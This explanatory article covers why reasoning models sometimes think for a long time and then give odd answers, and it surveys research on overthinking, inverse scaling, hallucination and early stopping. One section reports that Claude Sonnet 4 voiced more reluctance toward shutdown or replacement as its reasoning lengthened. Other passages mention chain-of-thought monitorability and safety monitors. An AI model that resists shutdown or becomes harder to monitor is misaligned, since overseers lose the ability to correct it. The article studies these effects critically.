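# Long thinking times and anomalous outputs in reasoning models

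## What is a long thinking phase, and what counts as an anomalous output?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Some products show the trace to the user, some show only a summary and some hide it. *What is a reasoning model?*, an IBM guide by Bergmann, credits OpenAI with introducing the idea in September 2024, when the company released o1-preview. Alibaba and Google followed within months, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with a technical paper detailed enough for other developers to follow. The research started earlier, and in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first results that convinced his team to mid-2023.

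Users of reasoning models sometimes report waiting unusually long and then getting gibberish, the same paragraph repeated many times, or no answer at all. The model may have thought for too long, but this is hard for users to tell because they see very little of what happened during the wait.

### How the text comes out

A language model produces text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. It takes all the text so far, meaning the user's question plus whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole calculation again on a text that is now one token longer. If q is the question and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, the probability of the complete output is a product:

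p(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = p(x₁ | q) × p(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

How much chance enters into each pick depends on a setting, the temperature. At zero the software always takes the likeliest token.

The model generates its reasoning trace in this way. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The trace starts with 5 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 25, then moves on to 3 and 7 and checks both conditions again. The failed guess stays in the text and every later token depends on it, so the model can correct the guess, but a mistake left uncorrected can also affect later steps.

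Writing helps because of how the network passes information along. A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes each token through a stack of layers from bottom to top. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker points out that a result from an upper layer can reach the lower layers at later positions only through the tokens in between. Because the stack has limited depth, a long enough calculation has to pass through written text. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research mostly from 2025, reports measurements consistent with this explanation. The reasoning models in those studies used about as many layers as the ordinary models they were built from, so the improvement seems to have come from longer text and not from more work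 on each token.

### Why traces grew long, and what a budget does

Developers first train a reasoning model on a huge body of text, as they do other language models. They then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and an automatic procedure adjusts it to make whatever earned a reward more likely. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero is the clearest example. According to Bergmann, DeepSeek asked the model to put its working between one pair of markers and its answer between another, then rewarded it for good final answers and for using the markers correctly.

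Neither reward depended on length, but elaborate reasoning still appeared, presumably because attempts that included checking and retrying reached the right answer more often, and each round of training made such attempts more common. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which outputs first got shorter as the model learned basic skills, then longer as it learned the planning steps that connect those skills.

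When the reward depends on the final answer, a trace with a bad step earns full reward if the answer is right, and an unreadable trace can earn as much as a clear one. DeepSeek's paper, which Bergmann quotes, lists "endless repetition, poor readability and language mixing" among R1-Zero's problems. DeepSeek largely fixed these in R1 by fine-tuning the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero is an old research model, and its failure rate is a poor guide to current products. Still, two of the complaints users make today were present in R1-Zero, the first reasoning model with openly documented training, and they came from the training method rather than a fault in the system serving the model.

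Making the trace longer is one way to use more computation on an answer. Researchers call this sequential test-time compute, to distinguish it from sampling several answers in parallel and taking a vote. A reasoning budget is a limit or effort setting that influences how many tokens the model uses in its trace. In early 2025, IBM's Granite 3.2 had an on-off switch, Anthropic gave programmers fine control over how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 had low, medium and high settings. A numerical limit caps the trace's length, while an effort setting only shifts the typical length, and two runs of the same question at the same setting can still differ widely. Thinking tokens also use up the context window, the longest stretch of text a model can handle at once, so a very long trace leaves less room for the answer.

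Whether a trace counts as long depends on the model, the setting and the kind of question, so no fixed number of tokens can define it. Raschka compares two OpenAI models of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, and finds that Luna used 80% more tokens at similar performance. A trace length that is routine for Luna might therefore be a warning sign in Sol.

### Tokens, computation and seconds

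Users judge a thinking phase by the clock, which is a poor instrument for the purpose. Three quantities are involved: how many tokens the model generated, how much computation went into each token, and how many seconds passed before the answer appeared. Multiplying the tokens by the computation per token gives roughly the total computation. The wait has other ingredients:

seconds waited ≈ time in the queue + (tokens ÷ tokens per second) + pauses + delay in the display

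A user who waits a minute for an answer cannot tell whether the time went to generation, a queue or a stalled display. In a hypothetical system that generates 100 tokens per second, a 6,000-token trace takes a minute. A 1,000-token trace takes only 10 seconds, but the user still waits a minute if the request first spends 50 seconds in a queue, or if the display stalls for 50 seconds after the answer is finished on the server.

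Safety checks can also lengthen the wait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards around its GPT-6 Astra model, warns that these checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Users of ChatGPT or the coding product Codex may then have to review an action before the task continues. For developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops. So on at least one current model, a long wait or a missing answer can have a known cause unrelated to the length of the trace.

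Computation per token used to be the simplest of the three quantities, because each token in a conventional model goes through the same stack of layers once. That became less certain in September 2026. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, followed up a report by The Information that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. Such a model runs its intermediate results through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. These internal passes are unrelated to the loops of repeated text that users complain about. Raschka explains the technique with a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs through its 22 layers twice. Each token therefore takes about as much computation as it would in a model with 44 separate layers, but the token count doesn't reflect the extra pass.

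It is unclear how far this applies to Astra. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some looping but considers the story unconfirmed. He quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and notes that a model with more ordinary layers would fit that description equally well. In the *Safety overview* (2026) that accompanied the launch, OpenAI does not mention repeated passes but acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

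If Pachocki's figure is right, token counts would understate Astra's computation relative to an older model's, but only modestly, and looping could not account for a hidden hundredfold increase in depth. Trace lengths are still hard to compare between models. According to Understanding AI's October 2026 article *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Astra can often answer fairly easy problems with no written working and writes shorter traces on hard ones. Looping may explain some of this, but Raschka attributes it mainly to capability, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct. On either account, a short trace from Astra and a long one from a 2025 model may represent similar amounts of work, so a finding about "10,000 tokens of reasoning" in the older model does not transfer directly to Astra.

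Comparing long and short traces within Astra is safer, provided every token gets the same number of passes. The Universal Transformer of 2018 could make more passes on some tokens than on others, so even an exact token count would not be enough to work out how much computation a model of that type had done. Pachocki has promised more detail on Astra's architecture.

### Kinds of odd output

"The answer was weird" covers at least seven different events, and an observer needs different things to recognise each of them.

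| Anomaly | What it looks like | What an observer needs to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Fluent text with a false conclusion | The right answer |
| Answers that differ between attempts | The same question brings a different result each time | Several runs of one question |
| Loop | The same text or the same steps recur without progress | Sight of the text; in a hidden trace a loop looks like a long wait |
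| Illegible reasoning | Nonsense phrases, stray words or mixed scripts in the trace | Access to the trace |
| Stray tokens in the answer | A foreign word or a scrap of code in an otherwise sound reply | The answer alone |
| Reasoning spilled into the answer | Half-finished working where the reply should be | The answer alone |
| No answer at all | A blank, an error message, or a trace that breaks off | Records from the service, to learn why |

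A few of these anomalies are less serious than they look. Some variation between attempts is normal whenever the temperature is above zero, and on an open question ("suggest a name for the shop") it is what the user wants. Reasoning that spills into the answer may still be sound. The harness, which is the program around the model that manages its conversation history, tools and settings, has to separate the trace from the answer. If it relies on markers like those in R1-Zero, one missing marker is enough to put the trace on the user's screen. An answer may be missing because the trace used up the whole budget, a safety monitor intervened, or the connection dropped.

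The most common anomaly, a wrong answer in good prose, is also the least visible. It draws no attention whether the model took two seconds or two minutes, while three words of stray Chinese in an English reply will prompt a complaint. Anecdotes about long waits are therefore mostly about the anomalies in the bottom half of the table, while benchmark studies, which score answers against a key, are mostly about those in the top row. Evidence about one group may not apply to the other.

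People often describe strange output as "out-of-distribution", roughly "unlike the training data", but the term can refer to two different things. One is an unusual context, where the text the model has to continue, including its own trace, bears little resemblance to its training data. A trace far longer than any in the training runs would qualify. The other is an improbable output, a token that was sampled even though the model assigned it a low probability. In the notation above, an unusual context is an unusual sequence q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, and an improbable output is a token xₙ with a low value of p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

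Unlucky draws and unusual contexts can occur separately. A model may continue an unusual context with tokens it rates as near certain, producing output that looks bizarre to a reader without any unlucky draw. A rare token may also be drawn in the middle of an ordinary paragraph. Setting the temperature to zero rules out unlucky draws but does nothing about an unusual context. A long trace creates more opportunities for both, because it contains more draws and its text drifts further from the user's question. Only experiments can show whether either one causes many of the anomalies in practice.

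### Four explanations for the same anecdote

If odd answers are more common after long waits, the length of the reasoning may be the cause, because the more the model writes, the more likely something is to go wrong. In that case, shorter reasoning budgets should reduce the number of odd answers to the same questions.

Question difficulty may also explain the link. Hard questions produce both long traces and bad answers, so the two are correlated even if cutting the trace wouldn't improve the answer.

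An error in the serving system, the hardware and software that run the model and deliver its output, might also slow a response and corrupt it. The trace might then be quite short, with the serving system causing the entire delay.

The last possibility is that the apparent link between long thinking and anomalous outputs comes from what people remember and report. Someone who waits four minutes for a nonsensical answer is more likely to remember it than someone who gets one after three seconds and tries again.

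Differences in question difficulty can create a stronger link between long runs and odd output than most people would guess. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of 1,000 hard questions and 10% of 1,000 easy ones run long. Hard questions give odd output 5% of the time and easy ones 0.5% of the time, regardless of how long the run is.

| | Long runs | Odd outputs in long runs | Short runs | Odd outputs in short runs |
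|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hard questions | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| 1,000 easy questions | 100 | 0.5 | 900 | 4.5 |
| All 2,000 | 900 | 40.5 (4.5%) | 1,100 | 14.5 (1.3%) |

On average, odd output appears in 4.5% of long runs and 1.3% of short ones, more than three times as often, even though length has no effect. About 74% of all odd outputs follow a long run. If users also forget half of the odd outputs that came quickly but remember all the others, long runs account for 85% of the odd outputs they remember. An honest user with a good sample of cases would wrongly conclude that long runs cause odd output.

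In this example, the difference disappears when we look at hard and easy questions separately. But real questions are not labeled by difficulty, and trace length is an unreliable guide to it. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on 2025 models in which reasoning length rose with puzzle complexity up to a point and then fell, although the models had tokens to spare, so they reasoned less on some of the hardest puzzles than on easier ones. They also cite a study that found trace length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data more than how much computation it requires. Familiarity could therefore also affect both trace length and the rate of anomalous outputs, and sorting questions by difficulty alone would not account for it.

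Running one question many times and comparing the long runs with the short ones holds difficulty and familiarity fixed, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning causes anomalous outputs. An early wrong turn may itself make a run longer, as the model tries to recover. In the extreme case, the model gets stuck in a loop and repeats itself until it hits the limit. In the most convincing test, the experimenter assigns the reasoning budget at random, counts the tokens each run actually uses, and records delays in the serving system separately from the time the model spends generating text.

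## Does thinking for longer make answers less accurate?

On hard problems, reasoning models do far better with a reasoning trace than without one. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six open models' answers with no trace and with a complete one. The models were all from 2025. Across four sets of questions, average accuracy was 36% without the trace and 72% with it. Accuracy rose from 13% to 67% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and from 26% to 62% on the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench.

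Accuracy gains shrink as the reasoning trace grows. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) held a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to a fixed number of reasoning tokens on 60 AIME problems. Accuracy was 28.2% at 500 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000, 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Researchers call this rise and fall an inverted U, though the fall here is only 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60.

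In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found a much steeper decline in accuracy. Whenever a model was about to end its trace, they replaced the end marker with the word "Wait", so that the model carried on. The smallest of their three models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 82.2% on the grade-school arithmetic problems of GSM-8K when it stopped by itself, after 385 tokens on average. Its score rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but had fallen to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens.

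All three were small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The model would have finished after 385 tokens, but the software kept it going for about forty times as long. Few users will ever see a model treated like this. The result is good evidence that forced continuation reduces accuracy. It is weaker evidence about traces that a model extends by itself, because a text full of inserted "Waits" is probably unlike anything in the model's training data.

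Comparing a model's ordinary long traces with its short ones doesn't show whether length itself lowers accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues let their R1 model stop by itself, runs under 4,000 tokens were right 71.9% of the time, compared with 44.7% for runs over 12,000 tokens. They take this as support for overthinking, meaning reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. But the 560 runs mixed AIME problems with easier ones, and the long runs came mostly from the harder problems, so difficulty alone could explain the drop.

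### Changing the length while keeping the question

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They looked for inverse scaling, which is performance that falls as a resource increases, in this case the length of the reasoning. They used nine models, all since replaced by newer ones: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B.

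In the controlled setup, the prompt included a number of reasoning tokens, up to 16,384, a phrase such as "think harder", and an instruction in capital letters to use all the tokens. OpenAI's models ran at their low, medium and high settings. Larger requests led to longer traces, though trace length only loosely matched the amount requested.

In the natural setup, the prompts didn't mention length. Each model answered every question five times. The researchers ranked each question's five answers by trace length, then compared accuracy across the ranks, from shortest to longest. Every question supplies one answer to each rank, so hard questions aren't overrepresented in the ranks with longer traces.

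Both setups have a weakness. The controlled setup is close to a proper experiment because the researchers decide which runs get a large budget. But it tests the effect of an instruction, and a model told to use 16,000 tokens on a trivial question may look for difficulties. The natural setup avoids this problem, but an early mistake can still be the cause of a long run rather than its result.

### Five ways to go wrong

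Gema and colleagues describe five kinds of failure that grew with longer reasoning. Irrelevant details distracted some models, mostly Claude models. Others, mostly OpenAI's, relied too much on a puzzle's resemblance to familiar ones. Models also shifted from sensible assumptions to spurious patterns and lost focus in long deductions. One model made more statements in favour of its own survival.

In the simplest task, the models were given two things, such as an apple and an orange, and had to count the fruits, with the answer always being 2. Between the description and the question, the researchers inserted one to five irrelevant items, either sentences about probabilities or snippets of Python code. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost perfect on the version with probabilities. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% in both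 setups, and to about 80% with Python snippets and large reasoning budgets. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five irrelevant items, but only in the natural setup.

In the traces, the model typically took up the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. This habit is sensible on exam questions, which rarely include irrelevant numbers.

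The probability sentences mostly didn't mislead OpenAI's o3, but references to famous puzzles did. One version of the task mentioned a room where two people have a 50.7% chance of sharing a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The models recognised the Birthday Paradox and started the well-known calculation, although the answer was 1. o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant sentences to these questions, presumably because the paradox became harder to recognise.

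In another task, which used real data, the models had to predict students' grades on a scale from 0 to 10 from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours had by far the strongest correlation with the true grades, at 0.73. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours, but as its reasoning budget grew, it relied more on sleep and stress, and its errors increased. Putting 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades into the prompt largely prevented this, though o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning. Given these examples, the models looked for the most similar student and used that student's grade as a guide.

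The last task was solving logic-grid puzzles, which involve using a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives where. The largest grids needed about 6,400 tokens if every deduction went smoothly, so the models had enough tokens to solve them.

| Task | Controlled setup, larger budgets | Natural setup, longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probability sentences | Claude models worse; o3 and o3-mini steady; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B better | Claude models, o4-mini and all open-weight models worse |
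| Counting, with Python snippets | Claude models worse; OpenAI models better | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 worse; most others changed little |
| Grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 worse; Qwen3-32B better | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini worse; most others flat or noisy |
| Grades, with examples | Flat, except for o3-mini | Flat, except for o3-mini |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini better; others noisy | All nine models worse |

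The logic puzzle results are the most informative. In the natural setup, longer runs were less accurate for every model. In the controlled setup, asking for more reasoning improved four of the nine models and had no clear effect on the rest. If length itself caused the errors, asking for more reasoning should have lowered accuracy. Gema and colleagues suggest that a stated budget may keep the model focused. They also report that the longest traces were full of second-guessing and attempts to resolve contradictions, so it seems at least as likely that the runs went wrong first and became long as a result. The same explanation may apply to R1's sharp drop in accuracy on the counting questions, which also appeared only in the natural setup.

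The Claude models' drop in accuracy on the counting questions is more convincing evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, because it appeared in both setups. It also appeared with a third prompt, which told the models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. However, the researchers designed these questions to produce failures. The same models stayed accurate as their reasoning grew longer on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM-IC, which also contains irrelevant sentences.

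GSM-8K was among the benchmarks with no decline, although Ghosal and colleagues saw accuracy on it fall to 70.3%. Their model was far smaller, and their software forced it to continue when it would have stopped. A model that is only asked to reason for longer can still finish early, which may be enough to prevent a decline on easy arithmetic.

### Longer reasoning and statements about survival

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 questionnaires on attitudes that matter for AI safety. One has 953 questions on how the model feels about being switched off or replaced. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted shutdown or replacement fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71–72% for R1. The researchers picked this questionnaire for closer study because its trends were clear. Most of the others showed flat or noisy results,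 so the findings don't show that longer reasoning makes models in general keener to survive.

Such a questionnaire also records only which statement a model chooses when asked, which may have little to do with how the model would act if someone really tried to shut it down. On a question with two options, 47% is close to chance, so we can't tell from the percentage alone whether Sonnet 4 had become more attached to its existence or just less decided.

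The content of the written answers does change. With reasoning turned off, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop existing, often with a question in the same trace about whether the reluctance was real or simulated. Whatever these passages mean, a safety check at one reasoning budget is a poor guide to what the model will output at another.

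### Questions of fact

Thinking for longer can help a student solve a maths problem, but not work out a stranger's birthday. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models from 2025 on three sets of factual questions, without access to search. At higher effort, OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly tripled its thinking, and its accuracy rose by less than two points.

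Zhao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. Suppose that the answer is an arbitrary fact, one that nobody could infer from the question. The model either stored some information about it during training or it didn't, and all later reasoning only processes what is already there. If A is the right answer, M the trained model and Y the output, then in the notation of information theory

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M)

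which means that the output can't carry more information about the answer than the trained model does. This sets a ceiling, but it doesn't tell us how close to the ceiling a short trace already gets. Some thinking can still help a model find what it has stored or combine several facts. Gemini 2.5 gained over six points on one of the tests when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often ended its reasoning too soon. Going on to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

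Wrong answers, however, often became more common. Zhao and colleagues prompted most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to admit that they didn't know. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, but not refusals. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the hallucination rate rose with longer reasoning by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b.

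Longer reasoning mostly affected how willing these models were to guess, rather than what they knew. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new hallucinations on SimpleQA came from questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. At higher effort, it attempted more questions and often got them wrong. Grok-3 mini changed in the opposite direction. It hallucinated less with longer reasoning, and in 93% of the cases where a hallucination disappeared, the model declined to answer instead of getting the question right.

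In one trace, gpt-oss-20b went from a tentative "maybe in 2005" to near-certainty after citing sources it couldn't look at. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that the final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort, and conclude that long reasoning makes wrong answers appear earlier. These percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the 17% point came after more tokens than the 46% point did at low effort. At high effort, the model probably took longer to reach its wrong answer, then spent much longer repeating it.

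### Right answers that turn wrong

A model may also reach the right answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by dividing each finished trace into steps at its line breaks, then cutting it before the first step and after every step. At each cut they added a fixed sentence saying that the answer had suddenly become clear, which made the model answer at once. If the answer was right at some cut but wrong at the end of the full trace, they counted a case of harmful overthinking. If the model kept reasoning after a right answer and its final answer was still right, they classed the extra reasoning as verbose.

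On GPQA, a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, harmful overthinking occurred in 22% of questions for a Qwen3 model and 20% for InternS1, another open model. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the rate was 33% for both. It averaged about 10% on tests that involved pictures. The two text-only models still gained from reasoning overall. The Qwen3 model's accuracy on GPQA rose from 37% with no reasoning trace to 56% with the full trace.

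Some of these lost answers may have been lucky guesses. GPQA offers four options, so a random guess will be right a quarter of the time. If the model's guess changes as the trace goes on, it has more chances to be right at some point. Ten independent guesses would include the right option at least once 94% of the time. Answers within one trace are far from independent, but Qwen3's average GPQA trace had 125 steps, and one right answer at any step was enough to count.

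Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, yet they found harmful overthinking in 24% of solved cases with open answers and 11% of solved multiple-choice cases. Luck can also hardly explain the AIME results, because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. But open questions may differ from multiple-choice ones in other ways, such as difficulty, so the comparison doesn't settle how much of the GPQA figure is luck.

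Guan and colleagues collected 16 traces from each of six models for each of 963 questions and cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens. At every cut, they asked for 16 answers to reduce the effect of single lucky guesses, then calculated the share that were right. On average, the full trace was 9.0 points less accurate than its best point, with a range from 5.6 to 13.4 points across the models. About 64% of the reasoning tokens came after the best point.

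The nine-point figure overstates the loss a user could have avoided. The researchers chose the best point in each trace after seeing which answers were right, and picking the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates it. Suppose the true chance of a right answer is 50% throughout a trace, so that thinking neither helps nor harms. With 16 answers at each of 32 cuts (about the number in a trace of average length), the highest-scoring cut will reach around 75% by chance. The researchers would then measure a 25-point loss where there was none.

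Guan and colleagues' own check shows the effect. The average loss was 11.1 points with 4 answers per cut, 9.9 with 8, 9.3 with 12 and 9.0 with 16. It was still falling at 16 answers, the most they had, so the true loss is probably lower, though these numbers don't show by how much. Chance can distort the measured loss most where a model is often unsure, which may be one reason why the measured loss was 17 points on GPQA but under 2 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems that the models nearly always solved.

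Some of the decline is real. Late in the traces, most additional steps did not measurably change accuracy. Among the steps that did, falls became more common relative to rises, and in some stretches outnumbered them. If accuracy were only varying randomly around a constant level, falls and rises would be about equally common.

Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases from AIME in which R1's answer had changed from right to wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the right answer at 4,000 tokens, then raised the possibility that it had counted some cases twice and changed the answer. In 16 cases, it tried another method and made a mistake. The text itself deteriorated in only 10 cases, for example into loops that repeated the same equations. Zhou and colleagues also report that changes for the worse outnumber changes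 for the better beyond about 7,000 tokens, but their counts don't match their description. They say that each count covers all changes from a given token budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as that budget rises. The count of changes from right to wrong instead grows from 31 to 83.

### Better reasoning or wider guessing

Critics have also questioned the left side of the inverted U, where extra thinking seems to help. Ghosal and colleagues argue that much of the improvement from "Wait" is an illusion, because longer thinking makes the model's answers vary more, and when its usual answer is wrong, some of the others will be right by chance.

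Their model treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with spread s. The reward is another bell curve, with width w, centred on the right answer, and d is the distance between the two centres. The average reward is then

1/√(2π(s² + w²)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + w²)))

A larger s increases the exponential term, because more answers reach the target, but shrinks the fraction in front of it, because the answers are spread more thinly. The reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at s² + w² = d². If the model's typical answer is within w of the target, any increase in s lowers the reward.

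When w = 1 and d = 3, the average reward is 0.004 with no spread, rises to a maximum of 0.081 at a spread of about 2.8, and falls to 0.038 at a spread of 10. This is an inverted U, even though the model's typical answer never moves closer to the right one.

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this by drawing several final answers from each extended trace and measuring their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they vary more. This measure is narrower than error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between separate attempts. On GSM-8K, the entropy for the smallest model rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%, below the 83.2% the model scored without any forcing.

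Forced thinking clearly makes a model's answers more varied, which plausibly explains why accuracy eventually falls. It is a less convincing explanation for why accuracy first rises, because a model that corrected some of its mistakes while becoming unsure about other questions would show the same pattern. More varied answers also can't explain the large gains on hard problems. An AIME problem has a thousand possible answers, so a model that guessed more widely would almost never be right, yet reasoning raised accuracy from 13% to 67% in the six models tested by Guan and colleagues. At most, the added variation explains the few extra points gained by making a model think past the point where it would have stopped.

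When a model's errors are scattered, it makes sense to divide the token budget among several independent traces and take the most common answer, because the errors tend to cancel out. Ghosal and colleagues did this with 16,000 tokens on GSM-8K and raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 10%, while a single forced trace with the same budget lowered it by about 12%.

### Stopping early

If a model often reaches its best answer before the end, stopping it there would save time and perhaps prevent errors. Guan and colleagues calculated how much a perfect stopping rule could gain if it knew which answers were right. Full reasoning scored 72%. A perfect rule that could only turn reasoning on or off for each question would reach 73%, and one that set the best token limit for each question would reach 76%. Reaching 81% would require choosing the best stopping point in every trace. These ceilings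 are probably too high, since they also depend on selecting stopping points where the answer happened to be right by luck.

Stopping early could reduce token use more than it could improve accuracy. The models could have matched the accuracy of full reasoning using 35% of the tokens with a perfect limit for each question, or about 14% with a perfect stopping point for each trace.

Real stopping methods have to decide without seeing the answer key. Guan and colleagues adapted three of them to their benchmark:

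- ThinkSwitcher learns to predict, from the question alone, how accurate the model will be with and without reasoning. It turns reasoning on if the expected gain is above a threshold.
- Predictive Scheduling learns to predict how many tokens a question needs and sets a limit before the model starts.
- ThinkBrake works while the model is writing. At the end of a step, it compares the likeliest next token with the marker that ends the trace, and stops the reasoning if log p(next token) − log p(end marker) is below a threshold. In other words, it stops the model when the model was already close to stopping.

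All three stayed below the ceiling for their type of decision. The benchmark also counted only reasoning tokens and left out the compute used to run the predictors.

Other methods monitor the trace for signs of trouble. Zhou and colleagues combined three signs: hesitant phrases such as "wait" and "actually", changes in the intermediate answer, and falling confidence. Stopping on these signs kept 97% of the model's peak accuracy with 60% of the computation.

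A simpler rule is to stop once the model's answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. Caldarella and colleagues tried this on models that reason about pictures, cutting the trace off at successive points to get the model's answer at each. Waiting for five unchanged steps shortened the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two shortened it to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%.

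More surprisingly, harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% of questions to 18.4% with the five-step rule and 14.1% with the two-step rule. A model can reach the right answer, switch to a wrong one for several steps and later recover. Because the rule treats a settled wrong answer the same as a settled right one, it sometimes ends the trace just before the model recovers.

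## Do errors become more erratic as reasoning gets longer?

A model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one each time. Accuracy scores don't distinguish the two cases, but the difference matters to a user deciding whether to ask again, because a second attempt is only likely to help if the model's errors vary.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of reasoning models' error is consistent and how much is unpredictable, and whether the mix changes as the models reason for longer. They were motivated by AI safety, because a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that fails unpredictably. They compare the unpredictable kind of failure to an industrial accident. Their measurements are also relevant to the more ordinary complaint that a model took a long time and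 then gave an erratic answer.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

The method comes from statistics, where the average error of a predictor splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model many times over. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and collected at least 30 answers to every question. They then calculated the share of the error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence:

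error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

The score for a set of questions is the sum of the variance on each question divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For example, each answer to a question with four options can be written as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the first option is right, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the squared distance between it and any wrong answer is 1² + 1² = 2. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an error of 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

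Now take a model that is right 40% of the time and picks each of the wrong options 20% of the time. Its error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the squared distance from there to the right answer is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, which is the bias². The other 0.72 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.72 ÷ 1.2 = 0.6. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table:

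| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 40%, one wrong option 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Guesses, 25% on each option | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 40%, each wrong option 20% | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Right 90%, one wrong option 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the measure based on logarithms of probabilities. They report that the squared-error version showed the same trends.

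### What they tested

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and since replaced by newer ones. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On these two tests, the 30 answers to each question came from three attempts at each of ten prompts, and each prompt contained a different set of example questions. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt, and a user who repeats the same question wouldn't see that part.

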